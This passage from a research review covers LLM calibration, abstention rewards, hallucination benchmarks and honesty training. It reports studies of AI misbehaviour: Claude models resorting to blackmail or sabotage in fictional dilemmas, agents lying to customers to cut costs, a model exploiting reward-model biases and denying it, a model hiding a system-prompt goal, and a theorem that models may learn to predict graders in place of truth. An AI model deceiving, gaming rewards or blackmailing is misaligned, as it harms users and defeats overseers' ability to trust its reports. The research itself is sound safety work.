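| Probe | A small network that reads the final layer's activations; the language model stays fixed |
| LoRA | The same small network, plus a set of additional weights inside the language model |
| LoRA with prompt | Additional weights only; the prompt asks whether the answer is correct, and the model replies "i" for no or "ii" for yes |

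During LoRA training, a penalty kept the model's predictions close to those of the original. The penalty reduced the calibration error from 29.9 points to 10.8, but it hardly affected AUROC, the ranking score from the 2022 experiments, which rose from 70.2% to 71.6%. Even with the penalty, the model still gave high confidence to many wrong answers.

The main test was a version of MMLU without the answer options, so the models had to write their own answers. This makes confidence harder to measure. In a multiple-choice test, the probability of each letter is a natural measure, but a written answer can have a low probability simply because there are many ways to phrase it. The probability a model assigned to its own wording was a poor guide to whether the answer was right, and it was no better in more capable models.

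Prompting did little better. The researchers asked models whether an answer was true, or asked for their confidence as a percentage, and the replies were badly calibrated in strong and weak models alike. More capable models were slightly better at ranking right answers above wrong ones, but the best of them still did much worse than the weakest model did after training. Sampling ten answers and counting how many meant the same thing gave good calibration but was very weak at separating right answers from wrong ones.

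Training on about 1,000 graded answers was enough to beat these methods, and worked almost as well as training on 20,000. More examples continued to help, but the gains became small after about 5,000.

The model had written the answers itself, so nearly all of the new information in this small training set was in the grades, and 1,000 bits are far too few to teach it the content of 57 subjects. The knowledge it used to recognise a correct answer must therefore have come mostly from pretraining, which is a good reason to call this surfacing.

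The probe's weaker results complicate that conclusion. It beat the prompting methods on multiple-choice questions but did not do well on written answers, where good results required changing the model's internal activations. So the fixed final layer did not contain the information in a form that a small network could easily use. The information may have been clearer in earlier layers, which this probe did not read, or the model may have had to learn to compute something new from knowledge it already had.

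The training transferred well. The training set contained almost no social science, but the confidence estimates were about as reliable there as in other subjects. Models trained on one format usually beat prompting when tested on the other, though going from multiple choice to written answers was harder than the reverse. The trained models were also less confident in their answers to unanswerable questions.

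To find out what the models had learned, Kapoor and colleagues replaced the answers in the training set with wrong ones but kept the original grades. A model trained on this set could learn which questions tended to be answered wrongly, but not how to check an answer. It did about as well as a probe, but clearly worse than a model trained on the real answers. The skill therefore includes both recognizing hard questions and judging the answer itself.

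Neither part needs to be self-knowledge. Mistral predicted whether Llama 2's answers were right better than Llama 2 did. General-purpose text embeddings worked about as well as the probe, though they only turn a passage into a list of numbers and have no access to the answering model. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that the estimates are probably not specific to one model. The Anthropic experiments of 2022 had found that models had a small advantage in predicting their own success. These results don't rule out such an advantage, since a model with more knowledge can be a better judge for that reason alone. But a thousand examples seem to have mostly brought out a general ability to judge whether answers are right, whichever model wrote them.

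For a user, that may be enough. In a small study with 181 participants, people relied on the model's answer more when a trained confidence estimate was high and less when it was low, and they largely ignored random estimates. The trained estimates helped the weakest participants most and did little to improve average accuracy. A more basic limit is that the method uses one set of weights to answer and another to judge, so the assistant still writes a false answer in the same confident tone, with a warning beside it.

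### Admitting mistakes and admitting other things

If a model can learn to judge its answers from so few examples, perhaps it can also learn a general habit of honesty. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) tested this in *Spilling the Beans* by training a model to admit factual mistakes, then checking whether it would also admit to very different things.

They took 385 high-school questions and made two short conversations from each. In one, the assistant gives a correct answer, and in the other a false one. The user then asks whether the answer was true, and the assistant always replies honestly. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on these 770 examples, training it both to give the answers, including the false ones, and to say truthfully whether each was correct.

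The tests were long tasks in which the system prompt gave the model a goal and instructions to keep it secret. For example, while booking flights for a conference, the model had to choose only American Airlines, even though this cost far more. Before the training, GPT-4.1 denied having a secret goal every time the researchers asked. After the training, which included nothing about goals, it almost always admitted having one, and it made false confessions in at most 1% of cases. Follow-up questions brought out between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task.

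When Li and colleagues trained the model only on the admissions and left the false answers in the prompt, most of the effect disappeared, so it seems to matter that the model learns to make the mistake as well as to admit it. Training on false answers alone cut the accuracy of its admissions from 99% to 72%. The full training may therefore work by first weakening the model's honesty and then strongly reinforcing it.

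The second experiment bears more directly on truth-tracking. The researchers chose very hard questions that GPT-4.1 always got wrong, usually with the same false answer, so that what it "believed" differed from the truth. They then trained one model to label its answers true or false according to the facts, and another to label them according to what GPT-4.1 believed. Training on the beliefs carried over substantially to secret goals, while training on the facts mostly did not. Accurate labels worked worse because they contradicted what the model believed, so giving them was dishonest.

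Another possible explanation for the results is that the training made the model worse at following system prompts in general, since confessing in these tests also meant disobeying the system prompt. When a user's request conflicted with the system prompt, the model followed the system prompt 61% of the time, down from 72%. Li and colleagues think this contributed to the confessions but was unlikely to be the main cause. The secret was also written in the prompt, so the model only had to repeat it. Reporting a goal it had picked up in training might be harder.

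In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) used a replica of an Anthropic test model that had learned to exploit invented biases in its reward model and to deny doing so. They trained a LoRA adapter to review the model's answers honestly, and switched it on only after the model had answered. The adapter judged correctly whether an answer exploited a bias 96% of the time, even when its training left out every topic related to gaming rewards. It caught about 96% of the bad answers, and its written reviews often named the bias involved. An ordinary Llama model without the invented biases caught only 46%, so the adapter must have used information from inside the test model.

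Such reports are not always reliable, though. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) fine-tuned models on narrow sets of bad behaviour and found that the models' descriptions of themselves could differ from their behaviour, depending on the subject of the training.

### How far good behaviour carries

Anthropic has studied how to make the training of its assistant, Claude, carry over to cases outside the training data. The research was about ethics rather than accuracy, but training for accuracy raises the same question. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, started from tests with fictional dilemmas, in which older Claude models sometimes resorted to blackmail or sabotage.

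Training on about 30 million tokens of similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well reduced bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the example answers also explained the assistant's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. But training on examples so close to the test did little to improve the models' behaviour in a broader set of audits.

A very different set of examples, in which a *user* faced a dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice, worked better. Training on just 3 million tokens of these produced the same improvement on the original test, and the resulting model also did best on the audits. The quality of the answers was crucial. The rate of bad behaviour was 19% when Claude didn't do a final rewrite of the answers to fit Anthropic's statement of its principles.

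Kutasov and colleagues taught models the content of those principles in two ways, through ordinary documents and through questions and answers in chat format. The chat format led to worse recall and more fabrication. They suggest that a model that learns new information as an assistant's answers may also learn that the assistant makes things up about that subject, much as Schulman had warned.

Other attempts have been less successful. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI before its post-training. The documents affected behaviour in similar settings, but the effects tended to disappear after the model learned to reason at length and did not carry over to more realistic tests. Anthropic's gains had survived reinforcement learning, so the outcome may depend on the documents, the model or the later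 training. Lindsey (2026), of Anthropic, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

In much of this evidence, a false statement could come from ignorance rather than dishonesty. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) addresses this by first testing what the model knows. A model plays a customer-service agent with access to the company's policy and the customer's record. Before the conversation, it answers a neutral question about what the customer is owed, and the researchers score it for lying only if it answers correctly. During the conversation, it has a private instruction to keep the company's costs down, but no instruction to lie. GPT-5.5 never lied in these conditions, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro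 lied in more than half of the conversations.

The researchers then tried to reduce the lying by training the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Fine-tuning it on conversations that ended with customers getting what they were owed reduced lying from 51% to 40% on new cases. The 95% interval for the drop was 3 to 18 points. The trained models passed the knowledge check about as often as before, so better knowledge probably doesn't explain the drop. The other methods they tried had no clear effect on how often the model lied. These included preference training, a short run of reinforcement learning, and selecting conversations in which a judge had found no lie.

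The experiments were small, with two training runs per method, and the new cases came from the same eight areas of customer service as the training cases. The knowledge check covers only what the customer is owed, but the count of lies also includes other false claims, such as invented fees. Still, a model that can state a fact when asked neutrally may deny it a moment later, and most of that behaviour remains after a modest amount of training on good examples.

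### Why rewarding true answers need not produce honest ones

More or better examples might fix some of these failures, but not the one behind the impossibility theorem of Friedl and colleagues.

The theorem needs an exact version of their distinction between truthfulness and honesty. If a question asks for the value of *Y*, the truthful answer is the actual value, and the honest one is the model's best guess:

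honest answer = argmax_*y* *P*_model(*Y* = *y* | what the model observes).

A football referee who relies on a mistaken linesman can make an honest call that isn't truthful. But Friedl and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, honesty and truthfulness coincide for a sufficiently capable model with enough information. Rewarding true answers then also rewards honest ones.

But it may reward equally well a model that predicts the evaluator's verdict, which they call an "evaluation simulator":

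simulated answer = argmax_*y* *P*(*Y* = *y* | what the evaluator observes).

Their example is a model that learns to say whether computer code is correct, with an engineer checking its answers.

1. The training set contains only programs that the engineer can judge without error.
2. On these programs, the honest answer and the engineer's verdict are always the same, so both policies earn full reward.
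3. After training, someone asks about a program with a subtle bug that the engineer would miss. An honest model that has found the bug says that the code is incorrect, while a simulator says that it is correct.
4. The rewards never distinguished the two policies, so a training method that has no other preference between them may produce either.

The result is stronger if the engineer makes mistakes during training that a model can learn to predict. The simulator then gets more reward than the honest model, and every model fully capable of maximising the reward becomes a simulator. Unpredictable mistakes need not have this effect.

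The proof assumes that the model and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so there is no confusion about what a question means. It also assumes that the model is never wrong about what it directly observes, and that the evaluator reasons correctly from what it can see. Most of these assumptions make honesty easier to achieve, so relaxing them is unlikely to remove the problem.

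The assumption that training has no preference between equally successful models doesn't hold for real training, which makes small changes to a particular base model and so will tend to find whichever policy is closer to that model. The theorem shows that a simulator is possible but doesn't give its probability. If a base model already has an accessible signal for truth, a small training set might teach the model to use that signal before it learns anything about its graders. Li and colleagues' experiment with beliefs is mildly encouraging, since training that matched the model's beliefs carried over furthest. But pretraining teaches a model to predict what people would write, so a base model should also easily predict what a grader would accept.

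The problem could arise in practice with Kapoor and colleagues' training set. Another language model graded the answers against an answer key, and the researchers confirmed that its grades were close to those of human graders. The training therefore rewards a good estimate of the probability that an answer matches the key, which is also the probability that the answer is true if the key is right. But if the key repeats a popular myth, a model could be confident in the myth and still look perfectly calibrated, even on new subjects, as long as their answer keys contained the same kind of mistake.

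## 2025–2026: Rewarding correct answers, guesses and abstentions

Training a model against a perfect answer key can still teach it to fabricate. The key shows which answers are right, but developers must also choose how to score a wrong answer relative to "I don't know". In reinforcement learning, that choice largely determines whether the model guesses or abstains.

### What a guess is worth

Suppose a model has probability *p* of answering a question correctly. If a right answer scores 1 and anything else, including "I don't know", scores 0, then guessing scores *p* points on average. Guessing therefore scores better on average than abstaining whenever *p* is above 0, even for a birthday the model has never seen, where its chance of being right is one in 365.

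Now suppose a wrong answer loses a point. An attempt is worth *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1, which is above zero only if *p* is above 50%. More generally, if a wrong answer costs *L* points, an attempt is worth *p* − *L*(1 − *p*), and answering pays only if

*p* > *L*/(1 + *L*).

A developer who wants the model to answer only when its confidence exceeds *t* should therefore set the penalty at *L* = *t*/(1 − *t*).

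| Right | "I don't know" | Wrong | Answering pays if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| 1 | 0 | −3 | 75% |
| 1 | 0 | −9 | 90% |

Rewarding abstentions has the same effect as penalizing errors. If a correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0.75 and an error 0, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the answer is more than 75% likely to be correct. Scores of 1, 0 and −3 give the same threshold.

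The model doesn't have to calculate *p*. Many developers use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each answer with other answers to the same question. Olmo 3's training used a similar comparison. Suppose a right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −1. If eight attempts produce two right answers, five wrong ones and one "I don't know", the average is −0.375, so "I don't know" is above average and training makes it more likely. If five answers are right and two wrong, the average is +0.375 and training makes "I don't know" less likely. When a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, "I don't know" always scores the same as a wrong answer, so training never favours it.

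### Benchmarks that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that the same arithmetic explains why fabrication persists after post-training. Developers choose between models and methods by their benchmark scores, and most benchmarks give credit only for right answers, so an abstention scores no better than a mistake. A model that guesses whenever it is uncertain will outscore an otherwise identical model that abstains.

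*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* checked ten benchmarks from four influential leaderboards in mid-2025. Nine gave essentially no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade answers out of 10, and its instructions suggest a 3 or 4 for an answer that doesn't help and a 5 or 6 for a fair answer with factual errors. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a made-up answer. The sample is small, and one of the leaderboards has since stopped updating, but the ten include several benchmarks that OpenAI and Google report for their own models.

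The *Nature* version also compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA's 4,326 factual questions. The researchers ran each model twice, once with the plain question and once with a note that only correct answers would earn credit.

| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, plain question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, plain question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
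| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

On the plain questions, o4-mini ranks first by accuracy, although it was wrong nearly four times as often as GPT-5-mini. When told to guess, GPT-5-mini answered almost everything. Its share of right answers rose by about 6 percentage points and its share of wrong answers by about 56, so roughly nine in ten of the extra answers were false, compared with 57% of the answers it had given before. GPT-5-mini had evidently been declining mostly questions it would have got wrong, and a sentence in the prompt was enough to make it answer them.

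Kalai and colleagues propose open rubrics, meaning that benchmarks state their scoring rules in the question. They tested the idea with a simple safeguard against fabrication. A model answers twice and declines to answer if it judges that its two answers disagree. Each cell below gives the average score without the safeguard and then with it.

| Model | No penalty, rules unstated | Penalty of 1, rules unstated | No penalty, rules stated | Penalty of 1, rules stated |
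|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The safeguard seems to make every model worse under ordinary accuracy scoring. When the question states the scoring rules, it helps every model, whether or not wrong answers are penalized. But without a penalty, declining has no benefit, so the model picks the better of its two answers instead, and it isn't surprising that a second attempt helps a little.

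Stating the penalty also helped only partly. The models generally declined more often as the penalty rose, but with penalties of 3 and 9 and no safeguard, all four scored below zero, worse than if they had declined every question. So they were still too confident to decline often enough.

Kalai and colleagues raise some of the other objections themselves. People rarely tell an assistant how sure it should be before it answers, so tests that leave this unstated are closer to ordinary use. Errors also vary in seriousness, since a wrong weight limit for a lift matters more than a wrong acronym. And scoring answers only as right, wrong or declined has no category for hedged answers such as "I would guess...".

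A more basic limitation is that the experiments measure what benchmarks reward but don't test how developers respond. Developers can penalise errors in training even if leaderboards don't. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it scored lower on accuracy than o4-mini, so the pressure from benchmarks can't be overwhelming.

### Reasoning training and lost refusals

Training for reasoning usually gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so it should discourage abstention. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) tested this in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* by training four small models on about 40,000 competition maths problems. They invited the model in every prompt to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer.

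After the training, the models almost never declined to answer. On word problems with no answer, the instruction-tuned, seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 declined 30% of the time before the training and 8% afterwards. In one example, someone writes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard and erases one, and the problem gives the average of the rest. The original problem said that the numbers began at 1. Without that detail, many answers are possible, but a model with ordinary reasoning training assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

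The researchers then had another model, o3-mini, spoil some of the training problems by removing information or adding contradictions. On these, only "I don't know" earned the point. They replaced 10% of the training set in this way and trained the models again. These are the shares of unanswerable questions that three of the models declined:

| Model | Maths, ordinary training | Maths, 10% spoiled problems | Facts, ordinary training | Facts, 10% spoiled problems |
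|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 1% | 81% | 1% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruction-tuned | 8% | 85% | 9% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 0% | 79% | 1% | 70% |

The fourth model, a maths model with only 1.5 billion parameters, barely changed until the share of spoiled problems reached 30%. Accuracy mostly fell by a few points. The tuned Qwen dropped from 90% to 85% on school maths, and losses on a set of 40 competition problems reached 10 points. With half of the problems spoiled, the base Qwen's average on solvable problems fell from about 55% to 45%.

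The expected rewards show why so few spoiled problems can be enough. If a model thinks a problem has probability *r* of being spoiled, its expected reward is *r* for declining and (1 − *r*)*p* for answering. Without spoiled problems, *r* is zero and declining is never better than answering. If 10% of problems are spoiled and the model can't tell which, it should decline only when *p* is below 11%. But if it notices a flaw and *r* rises above 50%, declining is better whatever *p* is.

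The same calculation suggests that the models learned mainly to spot faulty questions, since "I don't know" still earns nothing on a sound problem that is too hard for the model. Shi and colleagues take the carry-over from maths to facts as evidence that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge. However, the factual test contained only questions that nobody can answer, such as where all aliens are located, so a model that declined every factual question would have scored 100%. All the answerable questions in the study were about maths.

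### Separate scores for errors and abstentions

Before reinforcement learning of this kind became common, researchers tried to improve accuracy with preference training. In 2023, Tian and colleagues used DPO to train models towards the more factual of two answers, and one of the FLAME experiments took the same approach. But DPO normally uses a fixed set of answer pairs, even though the model's knowledge and behaviour change as it trains.

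Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, which first appeared in September 2025, used GRPO with the scores 1, 0 and −1. They trained Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, with eight and seven billion parameters, on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. In one version the models answered from memory, and in the other they also received documents from a search system. These are Llama's averages over the four tests:

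| Method | From memory: right / wrong / declined | With documents: right / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 32.1 / 53.1 / 14.8% | 37.7 / 54.1 / 8.2% |
| SFT on the correct answers | 24.8 / 75.2 / 0% | 41.1 / 58.9 / 0% |
| SFT with "I don't know" for unknown facts | 19.9 / 33.5 / 46.6% | 40.1 / 48.8 / 11.1% |
| GRPO, same score for wrong and declined | 36.7 / 63.3 / 0% | 52.2 / 47.7 / 0.1% |
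| TruthRL | 31.0 / 20.5 / 48.5% | 44.4 / 18.8 / 36.8% |

When the models answered from memory, TruthRL increased only abstention. Llama's accuracy fell by about a percentage point, and Qwen's fell from 22.7% to 18.6%. With documents, Llama's accuracy rose by nearly seven points and Qwen's fell by one. The paper's best-known result, a fall in wrong answers from 43.5% to 19.4%, comes from Llama on CRAG with documents, where accuracy also rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. In all of these averages, the model got more answers right when it had no reason to decline, perhaps partly because it made better use of the reasoning it wrote first.

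Still, Llama was more likely to decline questions it would otherwise have got wrong. When answering from memory, the TruthRL model gave 68% fewer wrong answers and 16% fewer right answers than the GRPO model that never declined. Declining at random would have reduced both by the same proportion. Llama already had much of this ability before the training. When Wei and colleagues sampled many replies from the original model and took the most common one, errors fell while accuracy and abstention rose. Training on correctness alone weakened this effect.

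DPO did much worse. The researchers used it to train Llama to prefer "I don't know" for questions it had failed in all 256 attempts, and the right answer for the rest. On CRAG with documents, the share of wrong answers stayed at about 44%. Repeating the process with fresh answers lowered the share to 29.5% by the third round, but it rose again in the fourth.

Wei and colleagues also changed the score for "I don't know" and left the scores for correct and wrong answers at 1 and −1. If declining scores *a*, answering has the higher expected score when *p*, the probability of being correct, is above (1 + *a*)/2.

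| Score for "I don't know" | Answering pays if *p* is above | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The model's behaviour changed in the direction that the arithmetic predicts. Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is the best score for an abstention because it gives the largest margin of right answers over wrong ones. But that measure also counts an abstention as 0, so it favours a model trained with the same score. Someone who thought a wrong answer was three times as bad as a right answer was good would prefer a score of 0.5.

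The reward also depends on reliable grading. Wei and colleagues normally used a language model to check answers against the key. When they replaced this grader with a simple rule, the trained model declined almost everything and got essentially nothing right. A rule that rejects true answers because of their wording makes answering riskier than it should be, so declining becomes the better choice.

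Models can also abstain too much when the grading is good. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same Llama model with several rewards on Natural Questions, without documents. The last two columns show the score per 100 questions after subtracting one or three points for each wrong answer.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score, penalty of 1 | Score, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
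| Prompt only | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% | −16.6 | −127.2 |
| Scores of 1, 0 and 0 | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% | 12.6 | −74.8 |
| Scores of 1, 0 and −1 (TruthRL) | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 23.4 | 0.4 |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 26.0 | −7.4 |

Rewarding only correct answers raised accuracy by nearly 18 points, while supervised fine-tuning on the same questions raised it by about one point. The reward also raised accuracy by 10 points on biomedical questions not used in training. So although this reward encourages guessing, it can also improve recall considerably.

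Training with TruthRL's reward lost that gain, and the Qwen model declined 83% of the questions. Gao and colleagues trace this to the start of training, when most groups of sampled answers that include an abstention contain no right answer. "I don't know" then repeatedly scores above average before the model can improve its recall. Once the model declines every time, all the scores in a group are equal and the model stops learning.

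KARL's remedy has two stages. The first trains on a mixture of questions, and for some of them only right answers earn a reward. In the second, the reward depends on whether any answer in the group was right. If one was, right answers score 1, and both errors and abstentions score −1. If none was, abstentions score 1 and errors score −1.

This protects accuracy but also encourages some guesses that are unlikely to be right. A model that is right 10% of the time has a 57% chance of at least one right answer in eight attempts, and if one is right, KARL treats declining as a mistake. That may be why KARL gives more wrong answers than TruthRL. As the table shows, KARL scores higher than TruthRL with a one-point penalty for each error and lower with a three-point penalty.

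Other papers modify the reward in similar ways. *REIN* (2026) also uses a group of attempts to decide whether the model can answer a question, and adds a separate reward for judging its own reasoning correctly. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) applies the idea to models that search the web. Its reward for declining is 1 − *p*, where *p* is an estimate of the model's chance of success, minus a correction if the model has been declining too much or too little. Before that correction, answering has the higher expected reward when *p* is above 50%, and declining does when *p* is below 50%. A fixed reward of 0.5 for declining gives the same threshold, but a smaller difference between the two choices on either side of it. When *p* is 90%, for example, the reward for declining is 0.1 instead of 0.5.

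### Rewards for honest confidence

All these rewards build one threshold into the model, although users differ in how much risk they accept. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, instead had the model give an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. Their reward is

*R* = *a* − (*q* − *a*)²,

where *a* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, which meteorologists have long used to grade forecasts.

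Honest confidence is the best policy under this reward. An answer with probability *p* of being right earns, on average,

*p* − *p*(1 − *q*)² − (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

The second term disappears only when *q* equals *p*. A model that is right 60% of the time earns 0.36 on average if it reports 60% confidence and 0.20 if it reports 100%. When *q* equals *p*, the reward is *p*², which grows with *p*, so the reward also favors giving the answer most likely to be right.

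Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier term alone, a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence would earn as much as a right one at 100%. A logarithmic score also rewards honest confidence, but if it replaced the Brier term, an honest answer at 50% would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer at 0% would earn 0. The Brier penalty never exceeds 1, so it can't outweigh the point for a right answer.

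Damani and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each with paragraphs to read. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had reason to be unsure. They tested it on HotpotQA and on six other sets of questions about facts, maths and science.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: calibration error | HotpotQA: AUROC | Other tests: accuracy | Other tests: calibration error | Other tests: AUROC |
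|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 53 points | 0.54 | 53.3% | 40 points | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 46 | 0.50 |
| Same, with a second model to judge the answers | 63.0% | 7 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 24 | 0.58 |
| Reward for correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 3 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 21 | 0.68 |

After training for correctness alone, the calibration error matched the error rate on both sets of tests, as it would if the model claimed to be certain of everything. Adding the Brier term almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and halved it elsewhere, with little change in accuracy. It also worked better than using a separate language model trained to judge the answers. The improvement on new subjects suggests that the model learned a fairly general way of judging its answers, though a calibration error of 21 points is still large.

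The comparison with correctness training is a little unfair, because that model had no practice in stating its confidence. A model that states its confidence honestly can still give false answers, so either users have to ignore low-confidence answers or the system has to withhold them.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) found a larger loss of accuracy. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, they trained an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on maths. Ordinary GRPO raised the model's average confidence from 0.88 to above 0.98, including on problems it got wrong. Damani and colleagues' reward improved calibration but gave lower accuracy than GRPO.

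Ma and colleagues attribute this to how the two goals interact during training. The model tends to be more confident in correct answers, so making them more likely also raises its average confidence. If the model is already overconfident, calibration requires lowering that average. This doesn't contradict Damani and colleagues' proof, which identifies the best final policy but not how easily training reaches it.

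They solve this by training the two parts of the reply separately. The reasoning and answer tokens receive the reward for correctness, while the tokens that state the confidence receive a calibration reward based partly on how many answers in the group were right. Averaged over five maths tests, the model was as accurate as with GRPO and 4.3 points more accurate than with Damani and colleagues' reward. Its calibration error fell from 43.5 points before training to 12.8.

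It is also unclear whether models should be trained to state their confidence as a percentage. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) reports that a model can state different confidences in replies that give the same answer. Its method instead rewards right answers for agreeing with the model's other attempts and wrong answers for disagreeing with them, so that agreement becomes a measure of confidence. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) also looks for a substitute for stated percentages, while *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps them but has the model rate its reasoning as well as its answer.

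### How current models compare

Almost all of these training experiments used models with eight billion parameters or fewer. For the largest commercial models, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) provides an independent test of factual knowledge in business, law, health, science, the humanities and software. Its net score adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, on a scale from −100 to 100. It also reports a hallucination rate:

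wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined).

The hallucination rate here is the share of wrong answers among all replies that were not correct, whereas Wei and colleagues use the term for the share of wrong answers among all questions. A model with 57% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 86% gives wrong answers to 86% of the remaining 43%, or about 37% of all questions, and its net score is 20. The rate can be high even for a model that makes few errors. A model that gets 90% right, 5% wrong and declines 5% has a hallucination rate of 50%.

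In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. This lowered most models' scores, so results from before and after the change aren't comparable. Artificial Analysis also keeps some questions private. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions were nearly identical, so leaked answers probably don't explain the results.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 is the most accurate model on the new version, answering 68% of questions correctly. Its net score of 46 implies that it gets about 22% wrong, for a hallucination rate of roughly 69%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the best net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. Together these imply that it gets about 59% right and just under 5% wrong, and abstains on nearly all the rest.

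Carbon therefore gives about nine fewer right answers per hundred questions than Fable 5.1, and 17 fewer wrong ones. Fable has the higher plain accuracy, but Carbon scores better if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about half the credit for a right one, a condition most uses easily meet. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has an even lower hallucination rate of 4%, but it is not among the top three on net score, so it presumably answers fewer questions correctly than Carbon.

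Carbon's results are the best evidence so far that a model can know a lot and still decline most of the questions it would get wrong. They are weaker evidence about how much training this takes, because the test measures only the finished model. Google may have used a reward like TruthRL's, far more post-training than any of these experiments did, or both.

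## 2025–2026: What post-training changes inside the model

With open models, researchers can separate the effects of pretraining and post-training because they have the weights from the end of each stage. They can check whether the base model already held some information, whether the tuned model still holds it in the same form, and how moving parts of one model into the other affects the answers.

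### Answers that a model ranks first but never writes

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked whether models store more facts than they express. They define knowledge as an ability to rank answers. For each question, they pair every correct answer with every plausible wrong one and compute

*K* = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs).

An external score uses only the model's output probabilities. They tried three: the probability that the model writes the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and P(True), the self-assessment score from the 2022 experiments. The internal score came from a linear probe on the model's activations for the question and a proposed answer. If the internal score gives a clearly higher *K* than every external one, the model has what they call hidden knowledge.

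One of their questions was which company makes the Volvo B58, which is a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma 2, an open Google model, usually answered "BMW". These are its scores for six answers:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 76.1% | 94.1% | 2.4% |
| Volvo | Yes | 1.2% | 92.6% | 8.0% |
| BMW Group | No | 0.1% | 98.0% | 6.5% |
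| BMW engines | No | About 0 | 24.5% | 2.8% |
| Stellantis | No | About 0 | About 0 | 0.2% |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | About 0 | 98.0% | 46.5% |
| *Pairs ranked correctly* | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The probe ranks both correct answers above all four wrong ones. But it gives every answer less than 50%, so a researcher who used it to accept or reject individual answers would have rejected them all.

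The full study used about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers per question from three models with seven to nine billion parameters, and added the correct answer if it had not appeared. On average, the probe's *K* was 40% higher, in relative terms, than the best external score's. The gap was 57% for Gemma but 14% for Llama, and no one has explained the difference.

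In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never wrote it in 1,000 attempts. Reinforcement learning that samples answers to the plain question would therefore be unlikely to elicit these facts. Choosing the sampled answer that the probe ranked highest raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. If the correct answer had always been among the candidates, the same method would have reached 32.0%.

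All three models had already been post-trained, so the experiment can't show whether post-training caused the gap or left it unchanged. Recognising an answer is also easier than producing one, for both models and people.

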